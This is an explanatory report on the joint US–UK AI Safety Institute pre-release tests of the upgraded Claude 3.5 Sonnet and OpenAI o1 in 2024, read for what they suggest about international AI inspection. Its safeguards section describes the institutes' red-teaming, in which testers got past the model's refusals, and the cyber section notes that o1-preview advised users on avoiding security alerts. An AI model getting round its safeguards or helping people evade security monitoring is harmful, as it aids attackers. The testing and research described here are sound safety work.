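# The joint US–UK tests of frontier AI models and what they suggest for multinational inspection teams

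## The two institutes and their access to unreleased models, 2023 to September 2024

In the last months of 2024, the American and British governments' AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI), both then about a year old, jointly tested two AI models before their developers released them. One was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on which the institutes published a joint technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The other was OpenAI's o1. Both were frontier models, meaning general-purpose models among the most capable of their time.

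If states ever sign a treaty that limits advanced AI, people from several countries will have to examine the same company's models and agree on what they have found. The US and UK, which are close allies, tried a mild version of this in their 2024 tests, with the companies' consent and without a treaty.

### Evaluation and verification

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's abilities or safeguards before its developer releases it. Safeguards are the measures that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. Testers may ask the model biology questions, have it try to break into a practice computer system, or spend days looking for prompts that get around its refusals. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) illustrates this kind of work with two early results. On 101 microbiology questions, the accuracy of the models the institute studied rose from about 5% to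 60% between 2021 and 2023. When its staff and the firm Faculty AI tried to get past models' safeguards, basic prompting worked immediately, while more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper, defines evaluations as systematic assessments of a system's safety-relevant properties. It adds that they set no conditions for release, so a system does not pass or fail. It also gives reasons for a government to run evaluations itself. In 2023 the companies that made the strongest models did most of the testing themselves, without a common standard, and nobody outside could check the results. Tests related to national security need very sensitive knowledge, which only governments hold. Ministers also hoped the tests would give early warning of dangerous abilities.

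Verification, by contrast, means checking whether a party is keeping to an agreement. An inspectorate is a standing body whose staff carry out inspections under a treaty. The best-known example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A country that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons declares what nuclear material it holds and where. The agency's inspectors visit the country's nuclear plants, count fuel assemblies, take measurements and compare the results with the operator's books. They leave seals and cameras so that they will notice if anyone moves material between visits.

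Unlike those inspectors, the people who tested AI models in 2024 had no declaration to check and no legal right to enter, and the founders of their institutes did not think of them as inspectors. In CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), a public interview at a Washington think tank, Gregory Allen raised the IAEA with Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the US institute, as a possible precedent for a network of such institutes, though he thought it a poor fit. Kelly named no single precedent and said the network had to be decentralized and nimble.

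### The British institute

The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government announced in April 2023. The taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, recalled in UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the science department employed one AI researcher when he arrived that June. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the permanent institute on 26 October, according to a letter from the science secretary to a parliamentary committee (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The institute launched on 2 November, the second day of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

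The institute is legally part of a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and has no statute of its own. The founding paper states that the institute is not a regulator and will not be responsible for release decisions. The Taskforce had begun with £100 million, and the government promised to maintain its 2024–25 level of funding every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the need remained. Allen put the budget at £50 million a year, about $65 million.

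UK AISI hired quickly by civil service standards. It had 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and aimed for 50 to 60 by the end of the year (Hogarth 2024, *Third progress report*). By May it had more than 30. Geoffrey Irving joined from Google DeepMind as a research director. In May the institute also announced an office in San Francisco, close to the companies whose models it wanted to test. It expected to borrow staff from several companies and civil society groups, which had offered to lend people while remaining their employer. The institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 and now reports a technical staff of over 100.

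### The American institute

The US Department of Commerce announced its own institute in the same month as the Bletchley summit. It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory known for measurement science. VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger* gives NIST's staff as about 3,400 and its budget as just over $1.6 billion. NIST also had a reputation for being short of funds.

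Congress then gave the institute $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, the money was for experts in capability testing and red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), a joint research centre, and a consortium of outside organisations, which had 280 members by July. But NIST's overall budget fell by more than 10% that year, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025) points out. The $10 million was less than a sixth of Allen's figure for Britain. The comparison is rough, since the US institute could also call on specialists elsewhere in the government. Kelly mentioned the defence and intelligence agencies for hacking, and the departments of Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services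 for biological risks.

Kelly became director in February 2024. Her head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. The institute has changed its name twice, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and to CAISSI in autumn 2026.

### No power to compel

Neither institute could make a company hand over a model. Kelly described the US institute as "not a regulatory organization". The Biden administration was preparing one binding rule, under the Defense Production Act, for companies that trained models with more than 10^26 computing operations, roughly ten times the amount used for the largest models then on sale. Those companies would have to tell the government that the models existed and what their own red teams had found, a much weaker requirement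 than letting testers in. A different part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, was responsible for the rule and had not finished it by July 2024.

Access therefore depended on promises. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had agreed to give the UK institute their latest models before release. Half a year later, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) cited reports that three of the four major developers had not done so. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, summarising a Politico investigation, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had released models without British testing and that only London-based Google DeepMind had given access. Hogarth's account from the same month is more positive and mentions "real engagement" from the leading companies, but it gives specifics about only one frontier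 model tested before release, so the two accounts are compatible.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also complained that testers could usually only send prompts to a model through an application programming interface (API), the channel that paying customers use, and could not see the training data. A company could also let them test one version and release another. Even a perfect test of a model, it added, would reveal little about a product built on it, because so much depends on who uses the product and where. It wanted Parliament to give the UK AI Safety Institute powers to demand access and to block a release. Parliament had not done so by September 2024, so access remained voluntary and could be withdrawn. The US government withdrew it for a time in 2026.

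### The memorandum of April 2024

On 1 April 2024 the British science secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding between the two institutes, which took effect immediately. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) is a short summary of the memorandum's key elements. Its exact wording matters because later accounts tend to embellish it.

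The institutes intended to perform at least one joint testing exercise "on a publicly accessible model", which either could have tested without anybody's permission. The tests of late 2024 went well beyond this, since they were on unreleased models. The two sides were more ambitious about methods and wanted a shared approach to evaluation, including the underlying infrastructure and processes. On staff, they agreed only to "explore personnel exchanges". The UK government's *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety* (2024), the press release of the following day, lists "expert personnel exchanges" among the means of cooperation in its opening lines, but further down says only that the two sides will explore them.

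The sentence on information has proved the most important. The institutes would share information across all their activities, but in accordance with national laws and regulations, "and contracts". A company that lets one institute test its model can therefore specify in the agreement what the other institute may learn. The commitments on testing, methods and staff also describe only what the partners "intend" to do, as is usual in a non-binding document.

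### Inspect, and how a test works

On 10 May 2024 the UK institute released Inspect, its testing software, under an open-source licence that lets anyone use and change it free of charge. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) describes Inspect as a software library that testers can use to examine particular abilities of a model and produce a score. In July, Kelly said the US institute had been able to build on British work of this kind.

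A tester using Inspect assembles an evaluation from standard parts: a dataset of questions or tasks, instructions for how to put them to the model and which software tools it may use, and a scorer. The scorer may compare the answer with a known solution or pass it to a second model that marks it against a rubric. Inspect then runs the whole set and keeps a log. Because the evaluation is code, an institute in Washington can in principle run exactly what the London institute ran. UK AISI and Meridian Labs' *Inspect* has kept growing and now comes with over 200 ready-made evaluations. Testers using the same software may still get different results, since they choose the tasks, the instructions and the number of attempts.

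Many of the tasks are for agents, which are models connected to software tools so that they can take many steps towards a goal. The British paper of February 2024 describes an agent that the research group METR built and told to steal a student's login details, with the student's consent. It made a plan, researched its target and drafted a convincing email, but got stuck setting up an account to send it from. For routine testing, the UK institute prefers "capture the flag" exercises, in which the agent must find a string of text hidden in a computer system. A computer can mark these by checking whether the agent found the string.

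A model's test results depend heavily on the tester. Elicitation is the work of adjusting prompts and tools so that a test shows what a model can do. A model that fails a hacking task may succeed once somebody rewrites the instructions, lets it run its own code, or gives it a way to recover from errors. According to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute had "a long way to go" before it could claim that its tests came close to showing the most a model can do. Scores can also come out too high if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so the institute uses separate tasks for tuning and testing.

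A score is hard to interpret by itself, so testers run the same tasks on a reference model that has already been released. If the new model does no better than one that millions of people already use, its release probably adds little of the kind of danger the tasks test for. The comparison is fair only if testers put similar effort into eliciting each model's abilities. If they spent a week on the new model and an afternoon on the old one, the new model could score higher even if it were no more capable.

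Two institutes could also publish very different scores for the same model if they allowed it different numbers of attempts. Models answer differently from one try to the next, and Pass@N is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a task on any one try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A model with a one-in-ten chance on every task in a set has an expected Pass@1 of 10%, but an expected Pass@10 of 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest also has a Pass@1 of 10%, but its Pass@10 is still 10%. Pass@10 is more relevant for an attacker who can see whether an attempt has worked and try again than for one who has only one attempt.

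All this takes time, and testers have little of it before a release. The UK institute planned its work in tiers. Automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Tests with more manual work would take another week or two, and a full investigation with outside experts would take several weeks. To save time, the institute wrote its methods and a draft of the report before it received the model. It also wanted companies to supply a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse requests, provide the means to train the model further, and promise not to log the test questions.

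### The first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024

Anthropic, one of the companies Politico had named, gave the UK institute the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before its release in June 2024. The two institutes jointly tested the upgraded version, which came out four months later. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, reported that the institute had confirmed receiving the original model, and that it was understood to be only the second any company had submitted. Anthropic's own policy did not require a full round of testing, because the model had not crossed the company's threshold of a fourfold increase in effective computing power. The company had it tested anyway, citing its voluntary commitments to governments among other reasons.

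Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* states that the UK institute tested a "near-final model" and shared its results with the US institute under the memorandum, then less than three months old. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), repeats this account. This was not yet a joint test, since the US institute only received the results. Kelly said at the end of July that her institute was still looking forward to its first pre-deployment tests.

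It is less clear how deeply the UK institute could examine the model. Anthropic's own staff used what the addendum calls "internal research techniques" to measure abilities that refusals would otherwise hide. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, infers from the word "internal" that the UK institute did not have these techniques, and argues that Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access had it granted any. This argument relies on what Anthropic left unsaid, but it fits the Ada Lovelace Institute's finding that testers usually got an API and little else. It is also unclear how much the "near-final" model that was tested differed from the one that went on sale. The UK institute told Hersey that it would publish some of its results later.

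### The agreements of August 2024

On 29 August 2024, the US institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it its own access to unreleased models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* calls them the first of their kind between the American government and the industry. Each agreement is a memorandum of understanding with one company. It sets up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after public release, and provides for joint research on how to measure abilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute also planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, "in close collaboration" with its British partner. The UK institute was therefore involved from the start as a helper, though going by NIST's description it was not a party to the agreements.

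NIST described the agreements but did not publish their text. Its description does not cover how long before a release the institute gets a model, whether it gets a version without safeguards, or what counts as a "major" new model. It is also not public whether a company may read or veto a report, what the US institute may share with its UK counterpart, or how either side can end the arrangement. These are the terms most useful to a study of inspection, and treaty inspectors normally have them in writing. The first test of the arrangement was the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, less than eight weeks after the announcement.

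## The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October to November 2024

Staff of both institutes tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024. It was a strong model for its day. Epoch AI's database entry *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024)* ranks it third of the 80 models the research group was tracking at the time. By May 2026 it had dropped to 157th of 248.

The two governments each ran their own tests in what they called a joint exercise. US AISI and UK AISI write in their technical report that each "ran independent tests" and that they worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. The short summary they published alongside it, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, uses the phrase "separate but complementary tests". MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), a report by a regulatory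 news service, put the word "joint" in quotation marks and called the testing parallel. The technical report therefore presents two sets of results side by side, with no agreed score for the model in any domain.

### Access

The institutes say only that they had a limited period with the model. They date the version they tested to 10 October. If they received it that day, they had at most twelve days before the release. Such short periods were common. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which was compiled from public statements with the help of an AI model, reports that METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview for six days in September 2024 and that the UK institute tested Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days in early 2026.

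The British terms of access dated from 2023. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), the government first asked the companies for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The companies refused, and officials dropped the request once they saw that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. But a company might then watch the tests on its own servers and adjust its model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models.

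The testers needed substitutes for the most dangerous questions. Geoffrey Irving, by then the UK institute's chief scientist, told TIME that they could ask about a harmless virus instead, because a model that gives detailed advice about it can do the same for a dangerous one. TIME reports that the institute used tests of this kind on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The US institute had a "helpful-only" version of the upgraded model, which does not refuse harmful requests and which ordinary customers could not buy. The institutes mention using it only to grade other answers, so it is unclear whether anyone also ran the biology or hacking tests on it. Still, Anthropic was willing to hand over more than the public product.

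### The order of work

Staff began with trial runs on a "development set", a group of tasks kept separate from the scored ones. They read the results by hand, looking for anything that had made the model appear weaker than it was, such as a confusing instruction or a broken tool. They then fixed the prompts and test environments, ran the full set of tests, reviewed the results and wrote up their findings.

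The last review found a few more faults, this time in the scored tasks. In the British hacking tests, for example, a change to the institute's infrastructure had made the agent's Python tool time out. The agent also had trouble finding the name of its target machine, because the testers had stored it in a system setting instead of the prompt. The institute fixed both problems, and scores went up. Sometimes the agent had found the answer but submitted it in the wrong format because the prompt was ambiguous, and staff counted those attempts as correct. Late changes can inflate a score, but these look harmless because they removed mechanical obstacles without helping the agent solve the problem itself.

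The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the model's release and published their results on 19 November, four weeks after it. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, its safety document for the model, mentions the joint test and a separate assessment by METR but contains no results from either. Anthropic concluded from its own testing that the model was more capable than its predecessor in every risk area, but did not need the stricter safeguards and security that the company calls ASL-3. The institutes drew no such conclusion, and state that nobody should read their results as an indication of whether the model was safe or appropriate for release.

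### What the tests had in common

Both institutes used the same basic design for their agents. The testing software sent the model a description of the task, a list of the tools it could use and a record of everything it had done so far. The model wrote out its reasoning and proposed an action. The software ran that action in an isolated Linux environment, added the result to the record and sent everything back to the model. This repeated until the agent submitted an answer or ran out of steps. The tools included a command line, a Python interpreter, commands for editing files and, for hacking tasks, software that turns compiled programs back into readable code.

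The institutes compared the upgraded model with the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, though not with all three in every test. They had deliberately tuned their agents mostly on the two Claude models, to be sure of noticing if the new model could do something dangerous that the older ones could not. A small lead over an OpenAI model may therefore only reflect the tuning. The testers also gave every model the same number of attempts and steps, whatever it cost to run, and spent far less in total than it would have cost to pay people to do the tasks. A user with more money and patience might therefore have got more out of any of the models.

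Most of the scores come with a standard error, a measure of how much a score might change with a different sample of tasks. The testers calculated it by dividing the standard deviation of the scores on the N tasks by √N. For a model that solves about a third of 40 tasks, the standard error is roughly seven percentage points, which is larger than many of the differences between models in this exercise.

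The institutes divided the work as follows.

| Domain | US institute | UK institute | Who published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,166 multiple-choice questions from five sets in LAB-Bench, a public benchmark | Task set not published | US only |
| Cyber | 40 challenges from Cybench, a public benchmark | 47 challenges, 32 of them private | Both |
| Software and AI development | Nine tasks from MLAgentBench, a public benchmark | 14 families of tasks, just over half adapted from METR's | Both |
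| Safeguards | Harmful requests from HarmBench, a public dataset | Requests from HarmBench and two sets of its own, plus ordinary science questions as a control | Both |

The US institute, which had the smaller budget, adapted its tasks from public benchmarks. The UK institute had built private tasks over the previous year. They used the same public dataset only to test safeguards.

### Biology

The US institute wanted to know how well the model could help with practical laboratory research. Models already did about as well as experts on textbook questions, so the testers would have learned little from another good score on those. The institute used five of the eight categories in LAB-Bench, a set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions. The largest of the five, with 600 questions, covers reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. The others cover laboratory protocols and how to fix them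 (108 questions), figures in research papers (181), tables in research papers (244), and cloning (33), which here means planning the many steps needed to assemble a piece of DNA.

The benchmark's creators had also given the questions to people with PhD-level expertise. These experts could skip a question by choosing "insufficient information", whereas the institute made the model answer every question, which allowed it to get some right by guessing. To make the scores more comparable, the institute credited the experts with the chance of a lucky guess on each question they had skipped. For example, if experts answered 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly, got 10 wrong and skipped 20, the adjustment would add a quarter of a point for each skipped question, raising their accuracy from 70% to 75%.

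The experts had been able to use software for the sequence and cloning questions, so the institute gave the model a Python interpreter with standard packages for handling DNA. With these tools, the upgraded Claude did slightly better than the experts on sequences. It did about as well as they did on tables, where it had no tools, and clearly worse on protocols, figures and cloning.

Without the tools, the model fell well below the experts on sequences too, probably because the questions require exact bookkeeping over hundreds of characters. They ask, for example, for every place where an enzyme would cut a long string of DNA letters, or for the complementary strand. Language models often make mistakes when they work these out directly, but they can easily write a short program that does it without error. The model may have known enough biology and lacked only a way to calculate. The institute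 treated the result with tools as more realistic, since real users often have similar software.

Tools had no clear effect on the cloning questions, but the test could easily have missed a moderate improvement. It included only 33 cloning questions, which gives a standard error of up to about nine percentage points, compared with about two for the 600 sequence questions.

These tests did not measure whether the model could help somebody make a weapon. The institute tested general research skills and left out knowledge of biological weapons. It also acknowledged that multiple-choice questions let a model reach the right answer by eliminating wrong ones, and that a better test would have people do real laboratory work with and without the model's help.

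The UK institute did not publish its findings on biology. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives some idea of its tests in this period. The institute had over 280 private, open-ended biology questions. PhD holders scored about 38% on them, and the best models had already passed that score at the beginning of 2024. The upgraded Claude's score on these questions is not public.

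### Cyber

Both institutes used capture-the-flag challenges and allowed ten attempts at each. The UK institute took 15 of its 47 challenges from a public student competition, CSAW. Security experts inside and outside the institute wrote the other 32 privately. Private tasks can be closer to the kinds of misuse a government worries about, and their answers are less likely to be in a model's training data. The prompts contained almost no hints. One gave the address where the flag was hidden and asked whether the agent could find it.

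The UK institute rated every task for difficulty, so that a score would say something about whose skills the model could match. Whoever wrote or adapted a task proposed a rating, and one of the institute's cybersecurity researchers then adjusted the ratings to make them consistent. For the competition tasks, they could also look at how human teams had done. The scale has seven levels:

- 0: no skills in the area
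- 1: technical non-expert, such as a software engineer who knows little or nothing about security
- 2: cybersecurity apprentice, with one to three years of professional experience
- 3: practitioner, with three to ten years
- 4: expert
- 5 and 6: moderately resourced and well-resourced states

Many tasks call for more than one skill, so a task could have several ratings. Breaking out of a restricted part of a Linux system, for example, counted as level 2 for exploiting weaknesses and level 1 for network operations. The institute had defined nine skill areas and tested six, leaving out social engineering, malicious code and knowledge of critical infrastructure.

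The upgraded Claude solved 90% of the 29 technical non-expert tasks at least once in ten attempts (Pass@10). The June version solved 82% and GPT-4o 52%. On the 14 apprentice-level tasks, the figures were 36%, 29% and zero, so the upgraded model led its predecessor by only one task, five to four. No model solved any of the three tasks rated practitioner level or higher.

The clearest improvement was in exploiting weaknesses at the non-expert level, where the upgraded model solved 82% of 17 tasks, compared with 59% for the June version. The difficulty ratings are rough. The raters knew which tasks were public, and the institute did not guarantee that the tasks resembled what people at each level do at work, so a score of 90% at level 1 does not mean the model could replace a software engineer who had taken up hacking.

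A failed task is hard to interpret, because an agent that gets stuck on the first of five steps scores the same as one that gets stuck on the last. The institute therefore had people work with the model on three tasks it had failed on its own, to find out how much help it would need. They could put hints in the prompt, such as a full description of the weakness, and see whether the model could do the rest. They could also follow the agent step by step, approving, editing or redirecting its actions, and help it when it got stuck.

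Even with the tester's help, the model did not complete any of the three tasks. On a task that required exploiting three weaknesses in a row, it consistently found two of them but made no headway with the third, a cryptographic one, even with extra hints. On another, it sometimes identified the right weakness but could not write a working attack, even when the tester supplied the strategy and part of the code. On the third task, which involved redirecting network traffic, it found every device on the network and made a correct plan but failed to carry it out. The automated score for all three was zero, but the probing showed that the model could often work out what to do and had more trouble doing it. That would matter to a government judging how useful the model would be to someone who could handle the last steps alone. Three tasks are too few to support much broader conclusions.

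The US institute ran Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions. Each challenge has a "first solve time", the time that the fastest human team needed during the competition, instead of an expert's rating. These times range from two minutes to almost 25 hours. The agent could send up to 100 messages per attempt. Halving that limit would have lowered the upgraded Claude's success rate by less than one percentage point, so the limit probably did not cause its failures.

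The model solved 13 challenges (32.5%) at least once in ten attempts, while the best reference model solved 14 (35%). On the average of single attempts (Pass@1), the upgraded Claude scored 26.5% and o1-preview scored 25.8%. Both gaps are far smaller than the standard error, and the institute found no measurable difference between the models. Nine of Claude's 13 successes were on challenges that the fastest human team had solved in 11 minutes or less. The hardest challenge it solved had taken people 75 minutes, and it succeeded in only two of its ten attempts. No model solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken people longer than that.

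Cybench is public, so its solutions could have been in the models' training data. The UK institute could check for such contamination by comparing its public and private tasks. The model did slightly worse on the private ones, as one would expect if it had seen some of the public answers, but the two groups were small and differed in content. The institute concluded that contamination probably did not explain its overall findings.

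Later models soon overtook these results. The UK institute kept using its difficulty levels, and in April 2026 UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks. The news site The Decoder put the same model at about 95% on technical non-expert tasks and 85% on apprentice tasks. These are average success rates, whereas the 90% and 36% from 2024 count a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, so the improvement is larger than the figures suggest.

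### Software and AI development

Governments have two reasons to test whether a model can do the work of an AI engineer. Such a model could speed up AI research, and it could help someone build a more specialised model for harmful purposes.

The US institute used nine of the 13 tasks in MLAgentBench. It dropped the other four because the agent would have spent much of its time getting a first version to work. In each task the agent has to improve a machine-learning program, for instance by making it better at recognising sea creatures in underwater photographs or by making a language model run faster. The agent had five attempts at each task, with up to 60 messages per attempt. Most attempts took less than four hours.

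Since the tasks measure different things, such as accuracy, error or speed, the institute converted every result to a common scale. If b is the baseline, usually the score of the program the agent starts from, h is the best human score on a public leaderboard, and s is the agent's score, then

normalised score = (s − b) / (h − b).

If the starting program labels 50% of images correctly and the best human entry labels 90%, an agent that reaches 70% has closed half the gap and scores 50%. The institute gave 0% to any agent that fell below the baseline or submitted nothing, and 100% to any that beat the best human score. Where there was no leaderboard, it used the highest possible score in place of the best human score, so 100% does not always represent a result that a person has achieved.

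The upgraded Claude averaged 57%. The institutes' summary gives 48% for the best reference model, while their detailed table lists the June version of Claude at 46%. The upgraded model had the best average on six of the nine tasks. With so few tasks, however, the standard errors were about seven points for the new version and five for the old, and the institute did not find the improvement statistically significant. Results varied widely by task. On a standard image-recognition task, the upgraded model scored 79% and the June version 40%, but on the task of speeding up a language model, the upgraded model scored 10% and the June version 47%.

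The UK institute's tests were broader. The tasks were grouped into families, each containing variants of one problem, such as repairing a faulty Linux server, finding bugs in a small software library, or answering questions that require browsing the web. Human experts needed between five minutes and 20 hours per task, according to METR's timings or, where there were none, the experts' own estimates. The upgraded Claude succeeded on 66% of software engineering tasks, compared with 64% for the June version. On general reasoning it scored 47%, compared with 35% for GPT-4o, the best reference model in that category. A small machine-learning category had two tasks. The model fixed a faulty training run in one attempt out of ten and never succeeded at removing duplicates from a large dataset.

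The 66% is an average of six task families with equal weight, although one supplied 1,000 attempts and another only 20. The upgraded model did much better than the June version at debugging small libraries (95% against 60%) and much worse at building an imitation of Anthropic's own programming interface (20% against 50%). Neither of these families had more than two variants, so the two-point lead could easily disappear with a different choice of tasks. The upgraded model had the highest averages, but the evidence for a real lead over the June version was weak. TIME nevertheless reported that the joint tests had found it better than any other model at software engineering tasks that might help accelerate AI research.

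The UK institute disclosed problems in its data. Testers had not run some tasks the intended number of times. Some attempts were labelled "incomplete", which could mean that either the agent or the software had failed. The institute believed it had sorted out most of these cases, but could not rule out that a few technical faults had been recorded as model failures. It also read some of the agent's work by hand. On the duplicates task, the upgraded model tried a wider range of solutions than the others, but never tested its program on a small part of the data first, as a careful engineer would.

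### Safeguards

Both institutes concluded that the model's safeguards were unreliable against people determined to get round them, and noted that this was in line with earlier research on other companies' models. They tested only the safeguards built into the model, not other measures a company can take, such as watching for misuse and closing accounts.

The two efforts were less independent here than in the other domains. The US institute collected its attack methods from the public internet, its own staff and the UK institute, which had prepared some of them for the June version of the model. The two governments reached the same conclusion partly because they had used some of the same methods.

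Testing safeguards produces thousands of answers, and someone must judge which are harmful. Both institutes used a language model for most of this grading and checked its work by hand, but they graded on different criteria. The US institute used the helpful-only version of Claude to rate how useful each answer would be to the person asking, from 1 (no help at all) to 5 (an exceptionally complete answer). It chose that version because an ordinary model might have refused to grade the most harmful answers.

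An earlier version of the grader had often given full marks to answers that staff thought were not very helpful. Staff therefore marked 50 answers themselves and rewrote the grader's instructions until its marks came closer to theirs. The revised grader gave the same mark as staff on 32 of the 50 answers and was within one point on 47. These figures probably overstate the agreement, since the institute measured it on the same 50 answers it had used to improve the grader. The staff had also marked by intuition, without written criteria.

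For most of its tests, the UK institute asked a simpler question, whether the model had complied with the request. One of its datasets was a private collection of requests for help with crimes, which it had written in consultation with the Home Office, the British interior ministry. For every combination of model, dataset and method, its staff reviewed at least 80 randomly chosen answers that the grader had marked as compliant, or all of them where there were very few. They agreed with the grader more than 95% of the time in all but one case, and more than 90% in that one. This review could catch answers wrongly marked as compliant but not harmful answers wrongly marked as refusals, so the true rate of compliance could have been somewhat higher.

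When a request asked an agent to carry out a harmful task with simulated tools, the institute checked every result by hand and scored how well the agent did the task, since a model can comply with a harmful request but do it badly. The institute had no direct measure of quality for the written answers, so it gave the model ordinary graduate-level science questions under the same conditions to see whether getting past the safeguards had also made it less capable. The model's accuracy on these questions hardly changed.

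## The test of OpenAI o1, December 2024

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, six weeks after Anthropic released its upgraded Claude. OpenAI had trained the model to write out a long chain of reasoning before replying, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Epoch AI's *o1* ranks the model first of the 86 the group was tracking when o1 was released. By mid-2026 it had dropped to 124th of 248.

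US AISI and UK AISI again tested the model before its release, shared their first findings with OpenAI and published a joint technical report. They reused most of their tests from October, covering three domains (biology, cyber, and software and AI development) but leaving out safeguards. They gave no reason for the omission, but the version they received lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public one. They compared o1 with GPT-4o, o1-preview and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the institutes' short summary for general readers, o1 was largely on a par with these models except in cryptography, where it could do more.

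### The tool fault and the second run

The testing software can run an agent's commands only if the model writes them in the right format. A formatting error may waste a turn or lose the whole attempt. The early version of o1 that the institutes received had several problems of this kind, both in calling tools and in formatting its output, so its raw scores would have partly measured how well it followed a format.

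Both institutes changed their agents' prompts and added simple mechanisms to help the agents recover from errors. When testing Claude, staff had prepared on the development tasks, run the full set and then corrected a few faults. After the full run with o1, too many faults remained, so staff returned to the development tasks, worked on the agents until errors became less frequent, and ran the full set again. They still warned that a version of o1 better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests. They did not publish scores from the first run, so outsiders cannot tell how much the repairs changed the results.

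METR had similar trouble when it tested an earlier version of o1 separately. The *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that o1 at first seemed weaker than a publicly available model on METR's tasks. METR then adapted its agent, partly by having it choose among six options at each step. With these changes, o1 did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done with the basic agent, and about as well as people who had two hours per task. METR still judged that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, including cases where the model used its tools incorrectly. METR did not know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training. After testing o1-preview in September, METR had written that it "could not confidently upper-bound" what that model could do.

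OpenAI's own testers got a similar result on the company's university-level hacking challenges, where o1 solved 13% and the older o1-preview solved 25%. OpenAI attributes the gap largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions.

OpenAI improved how o1 followed formats and instructions between a near-final version and the one it released. It is not public which version the institutes had. OpenAI decided that earlier results on the most serious risks still applied because the underlying model had not changed. That argument is reasonable for the model's knowledge but weaker for agent tasks, since METR had raised o1's performance from below a rival model's to above it just by changing the software around o1. The institutes were more careful and made no claims about any other version of o1.

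An inspection therefore needs enough time to run all its tests at least twice. Staff time is a bigger problem than computing time. Testers can run many attempts at once, but people have to read the logs, find the fault and repair the agent in that order, and they cannot know in advance how many rounds they will need. The UK institute had earlier allowed one to two weeks for automated tests with checking and reporting, and a second full run could easily use up that time. Inspectors would also save time if the developer had to explain on the first day how it had trained the model to call tools.

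The UK institute wrote that it did not have time to assess the upper limit of o1's hacking abilities. Its staff had worked through failed tasks with Claude to find out how much help the model needed, but they published no such work on o1. They also relied on an earlier test of o1-preview, in which the model had warned users when a technique might set off security alerts and advised them on how to avoid this. The institute thought o1 could probably do the same, since it was stronger on the automated tasks.

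### Cyber

The US institute again gave each model ten attempts at the 40 public Cybench challenges. o1 solved 18 of them at least once, a Pass@10 of 45%, compared with 35% for the best reference models. On single attempts, o1 averaged 34.5% and the upgraded Claude averaged 29.8%. With only 40 challenges, the ten-point lead on Pass@10 is little more than one standard error.

o1 solved every challenge that any other model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that no other model had solved. It solved one of the three in all ten attempts, another in three and the last in one. The fastest human teams had taken between 36 and 65 minutes to solve these three. As in the first exercise, no model solved a challenge that had taken people longer than 75 minutes.

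The limit of 100 messages per attempt may have held o1 back. It was no more efficient than the best of the other models on challenges that took few messages, but it kept solving more challenges as the number of messages rose, after the others had mostly levelled off. Halving the limit had made almost no difference to Claude in the first exercise.

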